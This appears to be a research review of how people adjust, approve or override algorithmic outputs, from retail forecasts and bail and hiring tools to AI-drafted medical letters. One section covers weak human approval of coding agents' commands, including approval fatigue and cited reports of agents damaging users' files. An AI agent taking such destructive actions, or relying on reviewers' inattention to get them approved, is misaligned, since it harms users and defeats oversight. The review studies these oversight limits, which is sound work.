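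The value of human changes also depends on what planners are predicting. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reported a retail field experiment in which people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the time horizon was long and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. One possible reason is that people find explanations for random ups and downs. In review meetings, Fildes and Goodwin saw planners look for a cause behind almost every recent movement in a sales graph.

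### When planners are not forecasting demand

At the British retailer, upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin wondered why a major company would pay people to make its forecasts so much worse.

The planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed, rather than how much customers would probably buy. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that would cover all but the most extreme demand. The shop would usually sell fewer than 550, so the figure was a poor forecast, but it could have been a sensible amount to stock.

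Details in the working paper fit this explanation. The system forecasts that the retailer's planners raised had typically been neither too high nor too low. Adding a safety margin to such forecasts would move about half of them away from actual sales, and 50.6% of the retailer's upward adjustments were in the wrong direction.

The retailer's planners were not necessarily making good stock decisions. They had never settled on an acceptable risk of running out, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock or too little. They also called their figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake them for estimates of likely sales. A developer who made the same mistake and trained the software on the edited figures would teach it to overestimate demand. Planners might then add their safety margin a second time.

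Clearer instructions may not stop forecasters from allowing for a company's stock targets. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites evidence that they do so even when they are told to predict only the most likely demand and have a financial incentive to comply. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, participants were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the target for keeping products in stock was high.

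Companies care more about profit than forecast accuracy, and the evidence on profit is mixed. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, in which merchants' power to override the system had a negative effect on average. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports another large field experiment, at a spare-parts chain, in which letting merchants adjust the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average. An adjustment that makes a forecast less accurate might still be good for the business, for example if running out of a product costs much more than storing it. The log would need to include the planner's aim for anyone to judge whether an adjustment was good in this sense.

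### The missing reasons

Few companies kept usable records of why planners made their changes. In a survey of 149 forecasters by Fildes and Goodwin, most said they documented their reasons (69% according to the 2007 article, nearly 64% according to the 2021 study). But none of the four companies the researchers visited did so effectively. Three had software with a space for notes, but planners could not use their notes to explain past adjustments to the researchers. Many notes were in unintelligible shorthand, and nobody had sorted the reasons into searchable categories.

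Sometimes the original output was missing too. At the pharmaceutical company, planners often reshaped the automatic forecast before the review meeting. They chose a stretch of past sales that produced a trend they liked, or dragged the trend line with a mouse until it "looked right". The company saved this version as the baseline and did not keep the automatic forecast. Managers called the final figures "System forecasts". A developer who looked for edit pairs in the company's records would have found the changes from the meeting but mistaken the planners' earlier work for the software's output.

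The researchers estimated the effect of the earlier changes by producing automatic forecasts with similar software. The median error was 14.8% for these forecasts and 14.5% for the planners' versions, so a good deal of work had made almost no difference. Yet marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change the forecasts, and the company used the system until 2015. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people prefer a model they can adjust, though the company also lost the evidence of what the model had got wrong.

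Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners should choose a reason from a standard list, which might discourage small changes based on unreliable information. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a newer system in which an agent based on a language model revises the baseline forecast through a restricted set of actions, each backed by evidence. This should leave a better record than a planner's shorthand. But a stated reason can still be wrong, and people who find explanations for random movements in a graph can easily supply a reason for an adjustment.

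### Does the size of an edit matter in text?

In forecasting, the size of an adjustment is a useful clue to how much it helps, partly because adjustments and errors are measured in the same units. A 5-unit change can remove at most 5 units of error, however much the planner knows.

Edits to text have no such limit, as the single misplaced zero in Anna's letter shows. If a developer discarded small text edits because of the forecasting studies, it would lose some of the most valuable corrections.

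Fildes and Goodwin's explanation, that large forecast adjustments are more reliable because making them takes nerve, may apply to text better than their measurements do. A clinician who changes a dose takes responsibility for a decision that could hurt someone, and probably wants a good reason even if the edit is tiny. Changing a greeting carries little risk however many words it involves. If the explanation is right, a text edit should be more informative when the editor has more to lose by being wrong. The forecasting studies cannot test this because they recorded how far planners moved each number, not the consequences planners would have faced for a mistake.

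## Do people who can adjust an output catch its serious errors?

Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, however much they have to lose. They miss serious errors for several reasons, and sometimes they edit an output but leave a serious error in it.

Unlike reviewers who rubber-stamp an output with barely a look, people with automation bias may examine it properly and still follow the system against the evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of this bias: omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice despite contradicting evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first piece of information one receives, such as a model's estimate. An anchored reviewer does edit the output, so a log records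 an intervention even if most of the error remains.

### Forecasts with large errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, the student-score task that Dietvorst and colleagues used. Before each block of five predictions, participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's. The researchers told them both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimates unchanged, and the other 184 could change them by any amount.

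People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. People who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale). But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who had to submit the estimates unchanged.

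Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, even though the estimate was already filled in and submitting it took no effort. Most of them were therefore not rubber-stamping, but they did not focus their adjustments on the serious errors. Sele and Chugunova counted an error of at least 26 percentiles as large, which covered about a quarter of the estimates. Participants adjusted these estimates slightly less often than the others (60% versus 64%). When they did adjust them, they also made smaller changes, averaging 9.6 percentiles versus 11.3.

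These figures imply that about 27% of the estimates people left unchanged had large errors, compared with about 24% of the ones they changed. A manager who relied on the unchanged estimates as the safe ones would have ended up with large errors slightly more often than one who picked estimates at random.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to serve as an "emergency brake". That is harsh, because the reviewers saw only the nine facts the model was given. A large error in this task usually means that a student did much better or worse than others with a similar profile, which the reviewers couldn't have known from those facts. Reviewers at work often know more than the system or can find out more. Anna's clinician, for example, could have looked up the prescription. The experiment shows that people edit freely when they can't tell which outputs are wrong, but it provides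 little evidence about whether they overlook errors they could have recognised.

Participants may have adjusted large errors slightly less often because they tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, and those estimates can be wrong by more. An estimate of 80 can be off by up to 80 percentiles, compared with at most 50 for an estimate of 50.

The adjustments probably contained some information, though too little to make up for their size. If the model's errors roughly follow a bell curve, its average error of 17.4 percentiles corresponds to a mean squared error of about 475. Moving 63% of the estimates by about 11 percentiles in random directions would add at least 75 to the mean squared error and raise the average error to about 18.7. The adjusted estimates had an average error of 18.0.

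### Errors that reviewers could have recognised

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers enough evidence to spot an AI system's mistakes. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

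Participants could confirm the AI's rating or change it to high, medium or low. One group did this first and then gave a judgement of their own, while the other group gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's rating. In the case where the AI was wrong, they responded as follows:

| | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) | Gave own judgement first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 37% | 66% |
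| Corrected the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |
| Changed the AI's rating to "medium" | 46% | 43% |
| Kept the AI's rating | 20% | 14% |

Across both groups, 83% of people changed the wrong rating but only 39% corrected it. The rest of those who changed it chose "medium", which was neither the AI's rating nor the one the witnesses supported. Anchoring would produce this compromise, although some participants may have been unsure. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have overestimated how often these reviewers corrected the error.

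People who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating made much better initial judgements, but most of the benefit disappeared once they saw the rating. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right then changed their answer. The remaining difference between the groups, 43% against 34%, could easily be due to chance.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's rating may also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw the AI's rating first correctly judged both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements and gave 260 people nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. The order made no reliable difference when the AI was right.

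When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its rating again made better judgements of their own. They rated the guilt of defendants whom the witnesses cleared as 18 out of 100, compared with 28 among people who saw the AI's rating first. But when participants had to confirm or change the AI's ratings, only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others corrected all three errors. An organisation that wants to know where its system is wrong might therefore learn more from the judgements reviewers make before seeing its output than from their final edits.

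These participants were ordinary people judging invented cases, and few simply accepted a wrong rating. Officials using real systems may disagree much less. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. This does not by itself show that officials rubber-stamp its ratings, because the 3.2% also covers prisoners rated low-risk, and those ratings may usually be right.

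### Reviewers with expert knowledge

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Unlike the participants in Zurich, the radiologists all had the evidence they needed, because they could see the images.

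The experiment closest to Anna's letter is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before sending. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two-thirds of these erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt with the errors inadequately. Together these figures imply only about 20 physicians took part, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

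*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots, clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. The drafts were also generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so some of the editing was probably trimming. A clinic could therefore have an override rate near 100% and still send out many serious errors, although the findings on editing and on missed errors come from different studies.

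One likely reason is that some errors take more work to find than others. A clinician can see that "Dear Patient" sounds stiff just by reading it, but has to remember or look up the prescription to know that 50 mg is wrong. Omissions may be even harder to catch, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. These differences might help explain why the physicians in Biro's study did so much worse than those in the emergency-department study, where five of six removed procedures that nobody had performed. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that fluent, assured writing could make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

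### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents that write software also run commands, such as those that delete files or install programs, and often ask the user for permission first. Many of these prompts offer only yes or no, but some tools also let users make changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives two examples. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit the details of an action before approving it, and Devin, a coding agent, lets users comment on its plans.

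Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many of them click through without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected all of those and nothing else would approve 99.9% of commands.

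Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Another Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

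Anthropic had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, which may have made them careless. Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

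Users reject plans more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be easier to understand than commands, and users probably see fewer plans. But someone may reject a sound plan just because they want something different, so this figure does not measure how well people catch errors.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people help plan and carry out an agent's work. The 248 participants used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, in a simulated environment. People helped repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, but in some tasks they made the plans worse. Being involved also didn't help them learn when to trust the results, perhaps because flawed plans often looked plausible.

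Sometimes even a careful reader lacks the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not include enough information. For example, an agent may ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the script can contain any code. As with the student forecasts, the reviewer cannot see what would make the output wrong.

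People who check one part of an agent's work carefully may still neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code approved four of the seven types of action less casually, including destructive commands and access to passwords or other secrets. Even so, a developer can leave a detailed record of corrections to an agent's code while barely looking at the commands it ran.

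Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported.

Approvals also may not reflect what users want. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired, in a hurry or used to doing so, not because they trust the agent more. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions need no permission could therefore stop asking a user who approved 50 commands in a row only because they were tired.

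### Does the control itself make people less careful?

None of these experiments tests whether a cosmetic control makes people less careful. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study could change estimates by any amount, the physicians could rewrite the drafts, and everyone in the criminal-case experiments could change the AI's rating. Anthropic's testers could only approve or reject. Dietvorst and colleagues did compare different limits on adjustments, but they measured people's choices and accuracy, not how closely people examined each forecast.

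The indirect evidence is mixed. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who could adjust the estimates were more confident and less accurate than people who could not, as one would expect if control made them complacent. But the people who could not adjust the estimates had no way to correct an error they spotted, so the experiment cannot show whether being able to make changes led anyone to overlook errors. He et al., by contrast, found that getting involved in planning and execution made people less confident in their decisions and took more mental effort.

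Being able to make small edits could help or hinder reviewers in catching serious errors. A clinician who has changed the greeting in Anna's letter may feel that the letter has been reviewed. But the clinician had to open the letter to change the greeting, and might have noticed an error in the dose. An experiment could test this by giving all reviewers the same drafts and the power to reject them, but letting only some reviewers make small edits as well. If those reviewers rejected fewer of the drafts with serious errors, the ability to edit would be the cause.

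### Human review as a legal safeguard

Several laws rely on human review despite these weaknesses. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Green quotes guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that a decision does not escape this rule just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

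The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires people to oversee these systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains. Green lists the original proposal for the Act among the documents that call for reviewers to have the competence and authority to override a system, and that warn about relying on it too much. A cosmetic control seems to fall short of that standard because it gives reviewers no power to correct serious errors. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

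Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers follow bad advice, override good advice, and often make decisions worse when they use their discretion. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it.

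One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the program's errors and biases but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use the program unless it changes some sentences, and its faults affect the sentences it changes.

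Green also criticises guidance that treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that more overrides provide only "the appearance of quality control", because people tend to override algorithms badly. Cosmetic edits would make such a rule even less useful, because an organisation could comply by encouraging staff to make a small change to every third output. Its records would then show frequent disagreement even if staff had corrected no errors.

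His argument is strongest when the algorithm is better at the task than its reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, broadly agree with Green, but they cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but where the AI did not outperform people, the combination did better than either. The combination also did better on tasks that involved creating something and worse on decisions. Drafting a letter to a patient is partly a creative task, and choosing the dose is a decision.

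Gaube and colleagues think human oversight can be effective under better conditions, though they accept that it can easily fail and that bad design can leave people responsible for harms they have no power to prevent. Reviewers need to understand the system well enough to recognise when something is wrong, and they need enough control to act on it. They also need time, training, clear responsibilities and useful information about the system's performance. Other people should look for patterns across many outputs that can't be seen in a single case. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports while a developer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy.

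Gaube and colleagues present this as a framework for designing oversight, not as proof that such oversight works. Green himself expects that better design could help somewhat, for instance by asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Later experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that asking for a preliminary decision may do little to improve the final one.

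The deeper disagreement is about what effective review would justify. Green thinks governments should not use some systems at all, such as facial recognition for police surveillance, and that competent reviewers would only make them harder to oppose. Before agencies adopt other systems, he wants them to show through experiments that people can oversee the algorithm, and then to seek public approval. Gaube and colleagues measure the success of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An edit log alone could not meet either standard, because it does not record the errors reviewers missed.

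## When do experts' overrides contain knowledge the system lacks?

An override can improve on a system's output only if the person contributes something the system doesn't have. Economists call this private information, meaning facts that the person can use but the algorithm cannot. For example, Anna may have told her clinician that her tablets make her dizzy, but no record available to the drafting model mentions it.

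People also need to recognise when their private information matters, because acting on every hunch will spoil correct outputs. They need to want the outcome the system is meant to produce, unlike the retail planners who raised sales forecasts to keep the shelves full. And they need the power to act on what they know, which a cosmetic control does not give them.

How often people override a system doesn't reveal whether they meet these conditions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, explain why with a model of a manager choosing among job applicants who have all taken a test. The manager also forms a private impression of each applicant:

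s = a + ε

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm and ε is random error. The manager's own benefit from hiring the applicant is:

(1 − k)a + kb

In this formula, b stands for qualities that don't matter to the firm, such as a shared hobby, and k is the weight the manager gives them. Overconfidence in reading people at interviews can have the same effect as favouritism, so k covers honest mistakes too.

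Managers overrule the test more often if their impressions are accurate, but also if they are heavily biased (a large k). Accurate impressions lead to better hires and bias leads to worse ones, so the firm has to look at how the hires turn out to tell whether a manager with a high override rate is unusually perceptive or unusually biased.

### The outcome nobody sees

Often nobody can observe how the rejected option would have turned out. Demand planners learn what sales were, but if a bail judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have been arrested again. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because people's decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or label.

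Known outcomes alone can be misleading. Judges try to release the defendants who seem safest, so the people they release may be a poor guide to the people they detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. It considers two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have behaved badly. Under these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

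### Call workers with a faulty score

The best evidence that experts can correct a system comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. The software sometimes read zeros in place of a family's real records, so some scores were wrong, though most were close to the correct value.

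De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

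Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly told these apart from other scores only at the top of the scale, where the tool marked reports for mandatory investigation and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake. A false alarm may be harder to recognise than a missed danger, since a long family history stands out in the records more than the lack of one.

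The workers could have produced this pattern without noticing the fault. Someone who ignored the score, listened to the call and read the records would also have investigated more of the reports with falsely low scores. But the workers did not ignore the tool entirely. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that met the threshold for mandatory investigation when scored on the correct data, up from 58% of comparable reports before. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. They seem to have combined the score with their own reading of the case.

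The recalculated score is still only a model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it isn't necessarily right. Some of the records had also changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores, for instance because someone had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered that information, the worker's decision would have partly caused the higher score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros.

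Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This supports the call workers' judgement, although the evidence consists of decisions by other workers in the same system and excludes families that were not investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason the workers succeeded. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and those hired later might not do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. Showing the data behind them might have exposed the false zeros, or might have persuaded workers they didn't need to check the records themselves.

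People without this experience do worse in the laboratory. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release and how loan applications would turn out. Most ways of presenting the algorithm's advice made their predictions more accurate, but the workers could not judge how accurate the algorithm was and did not adjust their reliance on it accordingly.

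The call workers' overrides contained a clue to the software fault, but the county would have struggled to find it in the log alone. The log would have shown workers investigating about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, which might have meant a faulty tool or overcautious staff. Comparing the displayed scores with the recalculated ones settles the question, but that comparison would have revealed the fault without the overrides.

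### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman and colleagues studied an online hiring test that worked as intended. Fifteen firms gave it to applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Among workers whose departures were recorded, half had left within 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25%.

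The researchers measured how often managers overruled the test by counting, for each hire, the better-rated applicants left unhired, then dividing the total by the largest total possible in that group of applicants. Suppose a manager has one job to fill and hires the only yellow applicant over three greens and a red. That counts as three exceptions, one for each green. Hiring the red would have counted as four, so the manager's exception rate is 75%. The average rate was 22%.

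Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar groups of applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures about 6% shorter. In the subset of firms with data on output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions were accepting shorter tenures in exchange for more productive workers.

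Because the data did not include job offers, a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later, since the firm eventually learned how long they stayed. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

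This only partly solves the selective-labels problem, because applicants who never got a job still have no recorded outcomes. Those who were still available later may also have had fewer alternatives and so more reason to stay, although the researchers found no link between hiring delays and worker quality.

The managers had private information from interviews and CVs. But they generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their impressions were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

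### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study may by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial. An algorithm scores both risks and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020.

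A lenient judge releases more risky defendants than a strict one and may therefore see more misconduct without being any worse at judging risk. The researchers dealt with this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that release rate

Both rates count only released defendants. If ΔM is negative, the judge's overrides make decisions more accurate. The judge's rate is known, but the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so its rate depends on an estimate of how they would have behaved.

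The court's rota made this possible because it assigned cases to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. The researchers took all the defendants below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they released was close to what it would have been if everyone had been released. The researchers then fitted a straight line through all the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

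The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and their estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share therefore had to achieve a rate below 13.8% to beat the algorithm. The researchers repeated the estimate at other risk-score cutoffs to cover stricter and more lenient judges.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the 69% is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, which implies that the people they detained were less risky on average than the people they released.

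These results depend on extending a line beyond most of the data. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

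The judges had fairly little information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided before the hearing, using a report that included the algorithm's inputs, and the hearing rarely lasted as long as five minutes. Their additional knowledge came mostly from details the algorithm did not use, such as a fuller description of the charges or a note about mental illness.

Pressure also affects whether judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea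 that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because the judge can point to it if the defendant reoffends. A judge may therefore have accepted a recommendation to avoid blame, even if they would have decided differently without it.

### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

A company can avoid the selective-labels problem by trying both the system's recommendation and the expert's override. The car-parts retailer mentioned earlier did this with a tool that recommended which products to stock. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchant's decision in the rest, so it could see how the product sold under each. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

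Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones, possibly because the tool has little sales history for newer products, while merchants may know why demand is rising. For older products, the tool has years of data, and a merchant's hunch is more likely to be noise. The retailer could therefore let merchants override the tool only for growing products.

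Companies may be reluctant to run such experiments on overrides they think are good. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, which blocked some price changes proposed by staff. To limit the business risk, it blocked only changes predicted to do relatively badly. The experiment can show whether those changes were worth making, but it provides little evidence about the ones staff were allowed to keep.

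### Asking only for what the system doesn't know

Even people with useful private information may express it badly. Suppose software predicts sales from past data, and a planner knows about a festival that isn't in the data. A planner asked for a forecast must estimate both ordinary sales and the effect of the festival. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking instead for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information it does not use. The paper proves, in simplified models, that asking for this adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a direct forecast when people make random errors.

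An invented example shows why. Suppose the software predicts ordinary sales perfectly, and the effects of festivals vary around their average with a standard deviation of 40 units. The planner's estimates of these effects have a typical error of 20 units, and the planner's estimates of ordinary sales have a typical error of 50. A direct forecast contains both errors, which combine to:

√(50² + 20²) ≈ 54 units

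An adjustment contains only the error of 20. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the developer gives each answer the best possible weight, the final prediction is typically off by 32 units with the direct forecast and 18 with the adjustment, compared with 40 without the planner. If the planner made no errors about ordinary sales, the direct forecast would be as useful as the adjustment, because the developer could subtract the software's forecast from it to recover the adjustment.

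Most edit controls don't record whether an override reflects knowledge the system lacks. A planner who changes 500 units to 560 may be responding to news of a festival, a different reading of past sales, or both. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something valuable. If so, a planner who gives both predictions equal weight and expects sales of 620 would enter 560 with or without news of a festival. The size of the edit would show how much the planner disagreed with the software, but not whether the planner had a good reason.

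However, an expert who is asked for an adjustment may still base it on a bad reason. A judge who wrongly believes that out-of-state defendants are dangerous would sincerely report a defendant's address as private information.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones?

| Study | What people could add | Was the system working properly? | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call workers (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the correct records | No, some inputs were wrong | Brought decisions closer to the corrected scores |
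| Hiring managers (Hoffman and colleagues) | Interviews and CVs | Yes | Managers with more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
| Bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Details in the pretrial report | Yes | More misconduct for about 90% of judges |
| Merchants (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Not measured | Yes | Lower profit overall, higher for growing products |

All four groups could override the system, so that power does not explain the differences between them. The call workers even had to ask a supervisor before declining the highest-scoring reports. A shared goal isn't enough either, because the bail judges did badly on the one goal the law gave them.

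The quality of the private information seems to matter more. The call workers could consult the same records the tool had misread, whereas the hiring managers relied largely on impressions they could seldom check. The large adjustments that helped demand planners may also have rested on firmer evidence than the small ones. But the call workers had an easier task, because a faulty system leaves more to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the workers improved on correctly calculated scores, where they might have done no better than the judges.

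Skill also varied widely among people doing the same job. About 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and the differences between judges were not just luck. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate one point worse relative to the algorithm, the rate in the second half was on average 0.69 points worse. Years of experience, party affiliation and having a law degree did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

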